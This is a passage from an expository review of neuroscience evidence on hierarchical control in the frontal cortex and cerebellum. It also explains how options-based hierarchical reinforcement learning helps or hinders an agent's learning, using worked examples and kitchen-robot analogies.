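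Unexpectedly, disrupting the rear site also increased errors when people had to hold something for later, a function the model had assigned to the front. Nee and D'Esposito responded by adding a pathway from the rear to an area in front of the middle site, and the revised model fitted both sets of scans better. The revised model may well be right, but they added the pathway after seeing the result, so that result can't confirm it.

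The absence of an effect in this experiment is weak evidence. The experiment did not disrupt the supposed top of the hierarchy, because the area with the greatest excess of output lay a little further forward than the middle site. People also answered correctly about 95 percent of the time, which left little room for some effects to appear.

The new scans reproduced nearly all of the original findings, with the notable exception of a link to cognitive ability. In the first sample, people whose middle areas had stronger outward influence did better on tests of memory and reasoning, with a correlation of 0.61. In the two samples combined, under the revised model, the correlation was −0.12. Nee and D'Esposito concluded that the original result might have been a false positive. This work therefore provides no good evidence that a more hierarchical frontal cortex makes a person more intelligent.

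A separate stimulation experiment is consistent with a limited role for the frontal pole. Gohil, Dippel and Beste (2016), in *Questioning the role of the frontopolar cortex in multi-component behavior*, disrupted the frontal pole while people stopped one action and switched to another. They found no effect on performance or electrical activity, and a Bayesian analysis favoured the absence of an effect. Their task placed little demand on working memory, but one would still expect some effect if the frontal pole directed everything behind it.

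### What frontal damage shows

Before the stimulation experiments, the best evidence for a hierarchy came from patients with brain damage. In a control hierarchy, high-level tasks need the low-level machinery, but low-level tasks don't need the high-level machinery. If the lower levels of the frontal cortex are towards the rear, damage there should affect both simple and complex tasks, while damage further forward should affect only complex ones.

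In 2009, Badre and colleagues tested 12 patients with frontal damage on the four tasks from the 2007 scans. Badre and Desrochers describe two groups of stroke patients, one with damage to an area just in front of the premotor cortex and the other with damage further forward. Each group had trouble at the level linked to the damaged area in the scans and at higher levels, but not at lower ones. Overall, patients had a 62 percent probability of a deficit on a given task. This rose to 91 percent if they had a deficit at a lower level, but only to 76 percent if they had one at a higher level.

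In 2014, Azuar and colleagues gave Koechlin's tasks to 26 patients and found deficits in the same direction. Patients with premotor damage did worse than healthy people at all three levels. Those with damage in the middle of the frontal cortex did worse at the upper two levels, and those with damage at the front of it did worse only at the highest.

The percentages in the first study are weaker evidence for a hierarchy than they seem, because higher-level tasks are harder, and a patient who fails an easy task will usually fail a harder one too, even if the brain has no hierarchy. The location of the damage is more informative, because a general loss of ability does not explain why problems start at a higher level when the damage is further forward.

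Nee and D'Esposito raise a second difficulty with Azuar's study, which is that its higher-level tasks contained the lower-level ones. A patient who can't link a colour to a button will fail every task that includes that step, whether or not any frontal area directs another. The 2009 study deals with this better because it varied the amount of competition at each level. Patients with damage just in front of the premotor cortex did progressively worse as competition increased in the second task, where scans had linked that area to competition, but their deficit in the third task did not change with competition. This pattern is more specific than a general decline on harder tasks, though it comes from very few patients.

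Together, the patient studies support the idea that higher-level control depends on the rear areas of the frontal cortex. They are compatible with the middle areas being at the top of the hierarchy, because they test which areas each level of control depends on, not where the strongest signals come from.

### Is it just difficulty?

John Duncan's rival account starts from the finding that many different tasks activate the same frontal and parietal areas, which he calls the multiple-demand network. According to *Response of the multiple-demand network during simple stimulus discriminations*, the network's activity rises with more subgoals, greater working memory load, strong competitors and task switching, among other demands. On the strong version of this view, these areas work as a uniform system that becomes more active as tasks get harder, and experiments on hierarchy find activity further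 forward in the frontal cortex because their higher-level tasks are harder.

*Task difficulty manipulation reveals multiple demand activity but no frontal lobe hierarchy* (Crittenden and Duncan, 2014) tested this with a very simple task. People saw four vertical lines and indicated the position of the shortest. The experimenters made the task harder in three ways, including adding lines and making the shortest line closer in length to the others. Adding a line doesn't add a rule about rules or require people to remember anything from earlier, so neither the cascade model nor the rule-depth account gives a reason to expect forward areas to become involved. Yet activity increased in multiple-demand areas along the lateral frontal cortex, with no sign of a hierarchy.

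This is a serious problem for anyone who infers rule depth from forward activity alone. But difficulty cannot explain why the front of the lateral prefrontal cortex was active in the easiest condition of Nee and D'Esposito's experiment, Delay, as well as in the hardest, Dual. People responded fastest and made the fewest errors in Delay because they only had to say "no" and remember one item.

The two findings are compatible, because the same area could respond to difficulty in one experiment and to a pending goal in another. The Delay condition does rule out the stronger claim that forward activity reflects only difficulty.

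Tasks can also be difficult in different ways. *Response of the multiple-demand network during simple stimulus discriminations* reports that degrading the motion of dots, or making irrelevant dots more salient, had little effect on the network even though it made judgements about the moving dots much harder. *The Brain's Topographical Organization Shapes Dynamic Interaction Patterns That Support Flexible Behavior* (2024) divides the frontal and parietal control areas into two subnetworks, one more active in harder conditions and the other less active. A single, uniform system that worked harder on harder tasks would not show this pattern.

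The broadest evidence against uniformity in the lateral prefrontal cortex is a 2022 analysis by Abdallah and colleagues of 14,371 fMRI studies, which Badre reviews. For each point in the region, they identified which other parts of the brain tended to be active with it. Position from back to front accounted for about 40 percent of the variation in these patterns, and position from top to bottom for about 20 percent. The rear was associated with eye movements and attention, areas in the middle with choosing responses and switching tasks, and the front with functions such as memory and empathy.

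Because the analysis covers so many tasks, a quirk of one experiment can't explain its result. It shows that the front and back of the frontal cortex differ, but not that either directs the other. It's also unclear why, for instance, studies of "cognitive control" fell further back than studies of "response inhibition".

Badre mentions work from Duncan's side of the debate in which areas of the multiple-demand network, from back to front, responded differently to reward and time pressure. Both sides now have evidence of some internal order, and they disagree mainly about whether abstraction explains it.

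### Networks instead of one gradient

Badre and Derek Nee reviewed the evidence in 2018 and gave up the idea of one smooth gradient with the front in charge. They proposed three zones, each part of a wider network:

- The sensorimotor zone, at the rear, selects movements according to simple cues.
- The contextual zone, in the middle, selects which rules apply at the moment.
- The schematic zone, at the front, draws on an internal model of the world, for example to keep track of a task that is waiting or of what would have happened after a different choice.

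One reason for the change was that the differences weren't confined to the frontal lobes. Choi and colleagues compared the 2007 activity patterns with known brain networks and found that three networks accounted for the differences between levels of rule, in the parietal cortex as well as the frontal cortex. Researchers have reported a similar ordering in the cerebellum.

Another reason was that the front of the frontal cortex becomes active even for simple, concrete rules if a person has another task pending, as Badre and Desrochers note. So it can't be the place for the deepest rules, although it may hold some of the most abstract information.

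The revision separates the hierarchy of representation from the hierarchy of control, which the original gradient joined. The front ranks highest in representation because its information is the most abstract and future-oriented, while the middle ranks highest in control because it has the most influence over the other areas. Abstraction and asymmetric influence, two of the three meanings of "hierarchy" that matter for comparing brains with machines, therefore seem to peak in different parts of the same piece of cortex.

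The situation can determine which goal to pursue, although people expect long-term goals to govern everything else. Nee and D'Esposito give the example of a researcher who wants to write a manuscript but is at a social event, where the sensible thing is to talk to people instead. A system in which goals only flowed downwards would handle this badly.

Nobody has yet found one property that puts all the areas in order. Badre considers rule depth, whether attention points outwards or inwards, and whether a task concerns the present or the future. Some experiments count against rule depth because they added a level of context but found no difference from back to front, or found it in an unexpected place. In one study, selecting an item already held in working memory activated an area behind the middle, which counts against the inward-outward idea because the task is thoroughly inward. The distinction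 between present and future fits best so far, but few studies have tested it directly.

Nee's later paper, *Integrative frontal-parietal dynamics supporting cognitive control* (2021), extended this present-to-future ordering across the frontal and parietal control areas. He found that areas at either end excited areas at their own level and suppressed those at other levels. Reviewers of the paper objected that three sets of areas with different functions might be three separate networks rather than a gradient. The objection seems fair, because any three sets that differ can be put in order, and it would take many more to show that the change between them is gradual.

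### What the neurons represent

Brain scans average over very large numbers of neurons, so recording directly from neurons should help test whether the frontal cortex is organised as a hierarchy. So far, these recordings have provided clearer evidence of abstraction than of hierarchy.

*Similar Response Dynamics Represent Opposite Behaviors and Rewards in the Frontal Cortex* (Yin, Radtke-Schuller and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which two groups of ferrets learned sound-sorting tasks with opposite rules, so that a target sound meant "act" for one group and "don't act" for the other. In both groups, frontal neurons responded more strongly and for longer to target sounds, which signalled that the animal should change what it was doing. If the neurons represented the movement, their responses should have differed between the groups. They seem instead to represent the need to change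 behaviour, whatever the change is. That signal is abstract, but it doesn't show that one frontal area controls another.

In a doctoral thesis from Munich, Wang reports recordings from mice and monkeys. In mice that switched between going and waiting as the context changed, separate groups of prefrontal neurons were involved in preparing an action and in carrying it out. In monkeys that had to protect a memory from distraction, different prefrontal areas took in information, stored it and retrieved it. Wang argues that the prefrontal cortex builds an internal map that mirrors the structure of the task. These divisions follow the stages of a task rather than the depth of its rules, so they are evidence against a uniform prefrontal cortex but not for the original gradient.

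The closest equivalent in people is a study in which Bradley Voytek and colleagues recorded from electrodes on the surface of epilepsy patients' brains during two of the tasks from the 2007 experiment. Slow rhythms in the lateral prefrontal cortex predicted bursts of fast activity in the premotor and motor cortex better than the reverse, and the link between the two areas grew stronger when the rule was more abstract. A hierarchy requires an asymmetry in this direction. However, the prefrontal cortex's influence on motor areas is not in dispute, so the study is only indirect evidence on whether one part of the prefrontal cortex directs another.

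As of 2024, Badre knew of no thorough test of the hierarchy in animals. Existing recordings suggest that neurons throughout the lateral prefrontal cortex carry most kinds of task information, with no large qualitative differences between front and back. In a few recordings from the monkey's frontal pole, no neurons represented rules. Either the human arrangement is unusual, or fMRI makes moderate differences between areas look like a division of labour.

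### What a designer could take from this

The old view suggests an agent with a planner at the top that sends subgoals to a middle level, which sends commands to the bottom. The revised view suggests putting the middle component in control instead. It would decide which rules apply, using detailed information about the present and input from the component with the most abstract, longest-lasting information.

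A kitchen robot, for example, might have to serve coffee at noon. Its planner holds the deadline, and its sensors detect that the carafe has cracked. In a strict top-down design, the planner keeps issuing "fill the carafe" until something stops it. In the revised design, the middle component receives both the deadline and the sensor data, selects the rules for making coffee in single cups, and sends the change down to the movements and up to the plan, which now needs more time.

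The 2016 model also suggests how such an agent could set a goal aside for later. When people had to concentrate on choosing the right rule for the moment, the frontal pole had less influence on the areas behind it. A designer could copy this by storing pending goals in a component whose connection to the rest of the agent can be temporarily reduced without erasing them. This is similar to what an output gate does.

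A designer can adapt the method of the patient studies to check whether a machine with several levels is using them, by removing one component at a time and seeing which tasks suffer. If the levels do separate jobs, removing the store of pending goals should impair tasks that involve a pending goal but not immediate tasks, while removing the lowest level should impair both. The tasks need to be matched for difficulty first, or the test will share the main weakness of the patient studies. Engineers can remove the same component from a thousand copies of an agent, whereas the neurologists could study only 12 people, with whatever damage their strokes had caused.

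## Does the cerebellum have a control hierarchy of its own?

Nee and D'Esposito wrote about the frontal cortex, but their scans also covered the cerebellum. D'Mello, Gabrieli and Nee (2020) analysed the cerebellar data in *Evidence for Hierarchical Cognitive Control in the Human Cerebellum* and found an abstraction gradient resembling the one in the frontal cortex. The gradient appeared in two separate groups of people and is probably real. They also concluded that some areas of the cerebellum direct others. That conclusion is much less certain, because the statistical method behind it can't establish direction and the cerebellum's anatomy is evidence against it.

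### A repeated circuit

The cerebellum takes up just over a tenth of the brain's volume but contains more than four times as many cells as the cerebral cortex. Anatomists divide it into ten lobules, numbered I to X. The front lobules and lobule VIII contain maps of the body and are closely tied to movement, while much of the rear outer part is active in tasks that involve memory, language or attention. Lobule VII alone makes up about 48 percent of the human cerebellar cortex, according to *The cerebellum and cognitive neural networks* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2023). Its subdivisions are called Crus I, Crus II and VIIB.

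The cerebral cortex differs in structure from area to area, but the cerebellum has much the same circuit everywhere:

1. Mossy fibres bring in signals, many of which come from the cerebral cortex by way of the pons, a relay in the brainstem.
2. These signals spread out to a huge number of tiny granule cells, which combine them in many different ways.
3. The granule cells' long, thin parallel fibres excite Purkinje cells, which provide the only output of the cerebellar cortex.
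4. The Purkinje cells act on the deep cerebellar nuclei, which send signals back to the cerebral cortex through the thalamus.
5. In the standard theory, climbing fibres bring error signals to the Purkinje cells, and these signals change the strength of the connections from the parallel fibres.

Tracing studies in monkeys show that these pathways form loops. Many frontal and parietal areas each send signals to a particular part of the cerebellum and receive signals back from it. Because the cerebellum's circuitry is so uniform, researchers usually assume that each part's function depends mainly on what it connects to.

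### Predicting movements, and perhaps thoughts

When someone lifts a kettle, signals from the hand take time to reach the brain, so they would react too late if they relied on those signals alone. According to theories of movement, the cerebellum learns an internal model that predicts the sensory result of a movement before it arrives. Any difference between the predicted and actual results then corrects the model. If a person expects a 1.5-kilogram kettle to weigh 1 kilogram, and each lift corrects 40 percent of the remaining error, their expectation rises to 1.2 kilograms after the first lift and 1.32 after the second.

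Masao Ito proposed in 2008 that the cerebellum does something similar for thought. If the circuit predicts the results of movements when connected to motor areas, it might predict the results of mental steps when connected to the prefrontal cortex. Some evidence supports this. D'Mello and colleagues describe an experiment in which magnetic pulses disrupted the posterolateral cerebellum during a working memory task. People made more errors, and immediately after the disruption they were more likely to use outdated information to predict what was coming. That looks like a failure to update a prediction, although a more general memory lapse could have a similar effect.

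An internal model doesn't need a hierarchy. The cerebellum might contain many predictors working in parallel, each connected to a different part of the cortex, with none directing another.

### The cerebellar gradient

D'Mello and colleagues looked for three kinds of control in the cerebellum. They used scans of 23 of the 24 young adults in the 2016 experiment, then repeated the analysis on 24 people from the 2017 experiment. Everyone did the task with letters and star positions, in its Control, Restart, Delay and Dual conditions.

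| Kind of control | What it involves | Areas engaged in the first group | Response times linked to activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | Using a letter or position to choose a response | Right lobule VI and right VIIB/VIII | Current trials |
| Contextual | Using the frame to select the rule in force | Lobule VI/Crus I and Crus II/VIIB, both sides | Current and later trials |
| Schematic | Holding a place in the sequence for later | Crus I/II, both sides | Later trials |

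"Later" here means the first trial after people returned to the original sequence. As in the frontal cortex, the areas nearest the motor regions dealt with the present, and those furthest away dealt with what was coming. The cerebellar gradient appears twice, unlike the frontal one. Activity goes from abstract to concrete in both directions from Crus I/II, through lobule VI on one side and lobule VIIB on the other. Maps of the cerebellum at rest show a similar doubling.

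The second group showed the same pattern, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance. This group provided less data, though, with 864 trials per person instead of 1,920 and three areas analyzed instead of eight. One of its correlations with response time narrowly missed significance (p = 0.051).

The evidence for the concrete level is also weaker than for the other levels. The researchers found the schematic areas by comparing conditions with and without something to hold for later, and they found the contextual areas in a similar way. But none of the four conditions only added more work with letters or positions, so to find the concrete areas they compared Control and Dual with Restart and Delay, which is harder to interpret. Every condition also involved following a sequence, which many researchers think the cerebellum is specialised for. D'Mello and colleagues acknowledge that the gradient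 might not appear in a task like sorting objects into categories.

### What mediation can and can't show

The researchers tested for a hierarchy using mediation analysis, which checks whether a third quantity accounts for the relationship between two others. For example, a café uses more beans on days when it has more customers. But among days when it makes the same number of coffees, the number of customers may not help predict how many beans it uses. If so, the number of coffees fully mediates the relationship between customers and beans.

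In symbols, X is the first quantity, M is the possible mediator and Y is the outcome. The analysis fits two equations:

M = aX + error

Y = c′X + bM + error

The indirect effect, the part of the relationship that goes through M, is a × b, and the direct effect is c′. If a is 0.8, b is 0.5 and c′ is 0.1, the indirect effect is 0.4 out of a total effect of 0.5, so M mediates 80 percent of the total effect.

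D'Mello and colleagues took activity in the schematic areas as X, the contextual areas as M and the concrete areas as Y. To test whether the cerebellum merely reflects a hierarchy in the prefrontal cortex, they first removed from each cerebellar area the activity predictable from its prefrontal counterpart. The indirect effect was still 0.25, with a 95 percent interval of 0.12 to 0.39. The direct effect was 0.05 (−0.09 to 0.20), and the contextual areas mediated about 85 percent of the total effect. In the second group, the indirect effect was 0.15 (0.06 to 0.24). The researchers concluded that the contextual areas are at the top of a cerebellar hierarchy, just as the middle of the lateral prefrontal cortex seems to be at the top of the frontal one.

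That conclusion goes beyond the result. The same numbers could arise if the contextual areas drive the other two, if the schematic areas drive the contextual ones, which drive the concrete ones, or if the signals run the other way. Only the first puts the contextual areas on top. The second is the strict top-down order that the frontal results counted against. The analysis also can't determine which area became active first, because it used one estimate of activity per area in each condition.

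In a further check using response times, contextual activity mediated the link between schematic activity and later responses, and the link between concrete activity and current responses. Mediation was not significant when either of the other areas was tested as the mediator. This is good evidence that contextual activity carries information relevant to both the present and the future, but it still doesn't show which areas direct which.

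"Full" mediation means only that the analysis couldn't distinguish the direct effect from zero. For schematic activity and later responses, the direct effect was −0.81, with an interval from −1.66 to 0.03. That is nearly half the size of the indirect effect (1.83) and in the opposite direction. The three kinds of area also overlapped at their borders, so the contextual areas might resemble both of their neighbours even if no signals passed between the areas.

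### How would the areas communicate?

Frontal areas can influence one another through long fibres that connect them. The cerebellar cortex has few if any such fibres, but D'Mello and colleagues suggest other ways its distant parts might interact. Some loops between the cerebellar cortex and the deep nuclei return to a different part of the cortex, including on the opposite side. In cats, neurons projecting to lobule VI sit among neurons projecting to Crus II. Networks of inhibitory cells and rhythmic activity might also coordinate distant parts.

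These routes make communication possible, but they don't show that it happens in this task. Parallel fibres, for instance, run for about 6 millimetres in primates, but the peaks of neighbouring areas in the human scans are at least 8 millimetres apart in a straight line, based on D'Mello and colleagues' coordinates, and farther apart along the folded surface.

A bigger problem is that researchers disagree about what the fMRI signal in the cerebellum reflects. D'Mello and colleagues think it mostly reflects processing within the cerebellum. Shahshahani, King and colleagues (2024) argue in *Selective recruitment of the cerebellum evidenced by task-dependent gating of inputs* that it reflects incoming signals, mainly along mossy fibres from the cerebral cortex. In rodents, even a large rise in Purkinje cell firing produces no measurable change in blood flow in the cerebellar cortex. If that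 holds for people, fMRI can't detect a cerebellar area's output, which the area would have to use to direct another.

Removing prefrontal signals only helps if researchers remove the right ones. In *A task-general connectivity model reveals variation in convergence of cortical inputs*, King, Shahshahani and colleagues (2023) scanned 24 people doing a wide range of tasks and tried to predict cerebellar activity from cortical activity alone. Models that used several cortical areas to predict each spot in the cerebellum did better than a model that used only one. The best model predicted about 45 percent of the reliable variation in cerebellar activity. Inputs converged most in lobules VI and VII, where most of D'Mello and colleagues' gradient lies, so an area there could still carry signals from the rest of the cortex after researchers remove those of a single prefrontal counterpart.

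D'Mello and colleagues anticipated this objection. They used principal component analysis to summarise activity across each whole lobe as a set of patterns, ordered by how much variation each one explains. They then removed more and more of the frontal and parietal patterns from the cerebellar data, and the mediation survived the removal of several. When they simulated a cerebellum that only copied the frontal lobe, removing one frontal pattern eliminated the mediation. In a simulation that mixed copied and local signals, removing the first pattern usually reduced the mediation sharply, but some remained.

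The simulations count against a simple relay in which each cerebellar area copies one frontal area, but they are less convincing against a relay when inputs converge and measurements are noisy. Suppose a cerebellar area exactly copies a cortical signal, but half of the variation in the scanner's measurement of that signal is noise. Subtracting what the noisy measurement can predict leaves half of the cerebellar variation, all of which could be mistaken for local processing. D'Mello and colleagues acknowledge that fMRI may be unable to separate a hierarchy within the cerebellum from one that spans whole networks. A more direct test would be to disrupt the cerebellum's contextual areas and see whether activity in its other areas changes while the input from the cortex stays the same.

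### Is the cerebellum doing more than receiving a copy?

The cerebellum is active in almost every task, so activity alone is poor evidence that it contributes to any of them. Shahshahani and colleagues instead looked for more cerebellar activity than cortical activity would predict. They reasoned that because granule cells use a lot of energy, the brain should boost the cerebellum's input only when a task requires the cerebellum.

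Researchers first tried the method on finger tapping, where they already knew what to expect. People with cerebellar damage have trouble making rapid alternating movements but can usually grip with normal force. In 16 healthy people, activity in the cerebellum rose when they tapped faster or pressed harder. It was higher for faster tapping, even though the connectivity model had predicted the reverse from cortical activity.

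The same people then did a memory task. They saw six digits, had to remember two, four or six of them, and typed the sequence forwards or backwards. On a quarter of trials the task stopped before they typed anything, which let the researchers separate taking in the digits from recalling them.

Cerebellar activity was highest when people recalled six digits in reverse order. The relevant cortical areas were also most active then, and the connectivity model predicted the cerebellar activity well, so this peak is not clear evidence that the cerebellum helps to rearrange items in memory. Cerebellar activity clearly exceeded the model's prediction only while people were taking in six digits, whichever way they would have to recall them. Two other versions of the model produced the same result.

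There is evidence of a special cerebellar role in getting a long list into working memory, but none of a special role in reversing or retrieving it. This is more consistent with the cerebellum helping with sequences than with it managing what people do with them. The evidence is limited because the cerebellum may still be necessary for a step that doesn't draw extra input, and because reversing digits is only one kind of control. Applying the method to D'Mello and colleagues' task could show whether the contextual areas get more input than expected from cortical activity when people select a rule.

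In another brain-scanning experiment, Chinese-English bilinguals switched between languages and did a separate test of cognitive control. Both tasks engaged lobule VI and right Crus I, but the detailed patterns of activity differed in right Crus I/II and right lobule VIII. The researchers described this as hierarchical processing. The result shows that some parts of the cerebellum respond more generally across tasks than others, but it doesn't show that one part controls another.

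### What happens after damage

If the cerebellum contributes to cognitive control, damaging it should impair control. In 1998, Jeremy Schmahmann and Janet Sherman described 20 patients with cerebellar damage who had problems with planning, attention, language and emotion. *Update cerebellum and cognition* compares the executive problems that follow damage to the rear of the cerebellum, such as difficulty switching between task sets, to those seen after prefrontal damage. The problems after cerebellar damage tend to be milder, according to *A Comparative Study on Cognitive Assessment in Cerebellar and Supratentorial Stroke*.

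Later studies differ on how common these problems are and which tests reveal them. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Impaired cognitive flexibility and disrupted cognitive cerebellum in degenerative cerebellar ataxias*, tested 29 patients whose cerebellum was degenerating and 23 healthy people. In a card-sorting test, participants had to work out the sorting rule from feedback, and the rule later changed without warning. The patients made errors on 27 percent of trials and the healthy group on 15 percent. The groups did not differ significantly on part B of the Trail Making Test, in which people alternate between numbers and letters.

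Patients with less tissue in Crus I, Crus II and nearby lobules of the cerebellum did not make more perseverative errors, in which a person sticks to the old rule, although they did make more errors of other kinds. Perseverative errors are the most relevant to a theory that the cerebellum supports switching, but they were instead more common in patients with less tissue in parts of the temporal lobe.

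Degeneration can also affect more than the cerebellum. *Subcortical contributions to associative learning and cognitive control in cerebellar degeneration* (Ulasoglu-Yildiz, Hari and colleagues, 2026) compared 27 patients with 28 healthy people. The patients showed more Stroop interference (a median of 55.5 seconds against 34) and needed more trials to learn which of two objects earned a reward (63 against 36.5). But their right caudate, part of the basal ganglia, was smaller too, and their Stroop interference was related to the size of the right hippocampus. The patients who learned the associations applied them to new objects about as well as healthy people did.

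Strokes damage a more limited area, so they should give clearer evidence. *Neuropsychiatric outcomes following strokes involving the cerebellum* (Muller Ewald, Deifelt Streese et al., 2023) found no statistically significant deficits in a group of 26 patients, on average more than a year after the stroke. This evidence is weak because only 10 patients took the Stroop test and only 8 of the 26 had damage confined to the cerebellum. Four of the ten were severely slow at simply reading words, yet as a group they had no unusual difficulty when the word conflicted with the ink color. Slow performance on a test of control can therefore come from slow speech or eye movements rather than poor control.

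By contrast, *Cerebellar cognitive affective syndrome (Schmahmann syndrome) following isolated cerebellar infarction* cites a rate of up to 84 percent for the full syndrome after such strokes. Recovery over time and differences in the tests might each explain part of the gap. Results on learning from feedback are just as mixed. *The Role of the Human Cerebellum for Learning* reviews 11 patient studies, of which five found a deficit, four found none and two were unclear.

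Cerebellar damage probably impairs control in some people, modestly and unevenly. These studies provide little evidence about whether the cerebellum has its own control hierarchy. To test for one, researchers would need patients with damage limited to the schematic, the contextual or the concrete areas, but the patients in Shin and colleagues' study had lost tissue throughout the cerebellum.

### A cerebellum that helps a cortex learn

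Computational models offer another way to see what the cerebellum might add. Pemberton, Chadderton and Costa (2024), in *Cerebellar-driven cortical dynamics can enable task acquisition, switching and consolidation*, connected a small recurrent network, standing for an area of cortex, to a second network standing for the cerebellum. At each time step, the state of the cortical network is:

new state = faded old state + signals within the cortex + sensory input + cerebellar feedback

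The cortical network's old state fades quickly, so without help the network soon loses information about earlier inputs. The cerebellar network takes the activity of 50 cortical units, spreads it across 1,000 granule cells and produces a few outputs, which go back to the cortical network. It learns by comparing its output with the correct answer a little later (about 150 milliseconds in the movement tasks), so it learns to predict what the cortical network should be doing next.

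In the first task, the model received one of six cues and had to draw the matching line or stay still. The researchers compared a cortical network with no feedback, one that received its own output as feedback, and one with cerebellar feedback. The network with cerebellar feedback learned fastest and performed best. With cerebellar feedback, a cortical network with fixed internal connections did as well as one whose internal connections could all change.

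Some of this advantage could come from size, because the cerebellar network has 2,000 learnable connections for this task and the version that received its own output has no comparable set. A better control used the same cerebellar network to produce the drawing directly, without sending anything back to the cortex. It had the same adjustable parameters apart from the feedback connections, but it failed to learn the task. The feedback loop therefore seems to matter, at least in this small model.

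The researchers then taught the model a second version of the drawing task, based on experiments in which a force pushes a monkey's hand off course, before returning it to the first version. The model recovered its old skill much faster when the connections within the cortex were fixed than when they could change, because learning the second task hadn't overwritten them. When each task also had its own set of parallel fibres, the model switched back almost perfectly on the first attempt. Sharing the fibres made the second task quicker to learn but slowed the return to the first, much like the trade-off between learning and interference that Musslick and Cohen described.

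This is an impressive way to avoid forgetting, but it leaves out much of what makes switching a control problem. The researchers assigned a set of fibres to each task, so the model didn't have to detect a change of task or select which set to use. In theories of the frontal cortex, gates and prefrontal goals do that job.

Experiments on mice support the idea that the cortex depends on such feedback even when the task isn't purely about movement. In one, inhibiting the output of the cerebellum made mice worse at judging which of their cheeks had received more puffs of air. In another, mice had to remember a cue during a delay, and interfering with the cerebellum's output disrupted the activity in the frontal cortex that distinguished the cues. Cutting off the cerebellar feedback had similar effects in the model. The mouse experiments provide causal evidence that the cerebellum influences the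 cortex, which the human scans can't, but this evidence is about the loop between the two structures, not about whether one part of the cerebellum directs another.

The model is much better evidence for a fast predictive helper than for a cerebellar hierarchy. Its cerebellum is a single network with no higher and lower levels. It could count as a controller because it changes the state in which the cortex works, but its signals are no more abstract than the cortex's and predict well under a second ahead. This control may also be temporary. In one simulation of a memory task, the cortical network gradually learned to reproduce the cerebellar feedback and then performed the task without it.

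On this view, D'Mello and colleagues' gradient has a simpler explanation. If the same predictive circuit is connected to cortical areas that handle different levels of a task, the cerebellum will show a gradient of abstraction even if none of its own areas controls another. The gradient would then reflect how the cortex is organised, and would be weak evidence that the cerebellum has a control hierarchy of its own.

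A designer could therefore borrow from the cerebellum by adding a small, quick-learning predictor to a large network that changes slowly. A kitchen robot might keep its general skills fixed and learn separate corrections for a heavy kettle and a light one, so that it could return to the heavy kettle without relearning how to handle it. The benefit may be smaller for machines than for brains. Removing the cerebellar feedback did less harm when Pemberton and colleagues trained the cortical network with more powerful artificial learning methods. The robot would also need a separate mechanism to recognise which kettle it had picked up.

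## When does hierarchy help an agent learn?

Hierarchy can greatly shorten an agent's search for good behaviour if its subgoals suit the task, and lengthen it if they don't. Most research on this question uses options, which Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, defined as having three parts:

- An initiation set, I, contains the situations in which the agent may start the option.
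- A policy, π, gives the probability of each action in each situation.
- A termination condition, β, gives the probability that the option stops in each situation.

A kitchen robot might have an option called "fill the carafe" that it can start whenever the carafe is under the tap. Its policy controls the tap, and β, the probability of stopping, is 0 while the water is below the fill line and 1 once the water reaches it. A single action also counts as an option that always stops after one step. A controller chooses an option, lets it run until it stops, and then chooses another.

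To choose well, the controller needs to know how much future reward each option leads to. If it always chooses the best option afterwards, the value of option o in state s is:

Q(s, o) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ + γᵏ max Q(s′, o′)]

Here k is the number of steps the option lasts, and r₁ to rₖ are the rewards along the way. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The option stops in state s′, and "max" is taken over the options o′ available there, giving the value of the best one. E is the average over everything random, including k.

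Suppose γ is 0.9. "Walk to the door" takes five steps, gives no reward, and ends where the best next option is worth 10, so its value is 0.9⁵ × 10, or about 5.9. "Pick up the cup" takes two steps, gives a reward of 1 on the second, and ends where the best next option is worth 5, so its value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × 5, or 4.95. The controller should therefore walk to the door. If every option lasts one step, this calculation reduces to the ordinary equation for a flat agent.

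### A smaller search

Suppose a robot on a large open floor can move one square at a time north, south, east or west. It then has 4²⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, ways to make 20 moves. If it instead chooses only among four options, each of which moves it five squares in one direction, 20 moves take four choices, and there are 4⁴, or 256, sequences to search.

If the goal is ten squares east and ten north, six of the 256 sequences reach it, or about one in 43. Only about one in six million sequences of single moves reaches it.

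If the goal is instead eight squares east and twelve north, and the robot must stop there, the goal is still 20 single moves away. But the options only stop at multiples of five squares, so no sequence of options reaches the goal, however long the robot trains. A designer can fix this by also allowing single moves, but then there are about 1.17 trillion ways to fill 20 steps, slightly more than without the options.

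The options can also carry the robot past a nearby goal. If the goal is two squares east and one north, a robot choosing at random among the four single moves has a 4.7 percent chance of reaching it in three choices. If the robot can also choose any of the four options, the chance falls to 0.6 percent.

Sutton and colleagues showed both effects in a grid of four rooms joined by doorways. They supplied eight options, each leading from anywhere in a room to one of its two doorways. Planning began at the goal and worked outwards in rounds. When the goal was in a doorway, planning with single moves extended accurate values by one square per round, while planning with options covered every room in two rounds.

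When the goal was in the middle of a room, the doorway options alone could never fully solve the task. With both doorway options and single-square moves, planning progressed square by square for two rounds, then room by room, and produced good estimates everywhere by the fourth round. In learning experiments, agents with options reached the goal sooner even on their first attempt. But when the goal was mid-room, agents with only doorway options did worse in the long run, because they could reach it only by chance while moving between doorways.

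Matthews, Kanervisto and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces*, use an equation from Fruit and Lazaric that captures this trade-off. An agent's regret is the reward it misses by not behaving perfectly from the start:

total regret = regret from choosing among the options + T × (V* − V*ₒ)

Here, T is the number of steps, V* is the best possible performance, and V*ₒ is the best possible performance using only the options. Options usually reduce the first term because the agent makes fewer decisions. But if perfect behaviour earns 1 point per step and the best use of the options earns 0.9, even a perfect controller falls short by 100 points over 1,000 steps and 100,000 over a million.

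### What an agent could gain, and what it costs

*Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025) reviews the field and describes several possible benefits of hierarchy, including better exploration. A robot that picks a random direction at every step keeps undoing its own progress, and after 20 steps it is typically about 4.5 squares from its start. If it instead picks four random options that each move it five squares in one direction, it is typically 10 squares away.

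Credit assignment, working out which earlier choices led to a result, may also get easier. If each update passes information back by one decision, information about a reward 20 steps away takes 20 updates to reach the start with single moves, but only four with five-step options. Options also help with planning because the agent has fewer predictions to get right. An agent whose model is right 99 percent of the time has an 82 percent chance of making 20 correct predictions in a row, but a 96 percent chance of making four. This assumes that the agent can predict the result of a whole option as accurately as the result of one step, which may not be true.

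The last benefit is transfer, as when the robot reuses "fill the carafe" to make tea.

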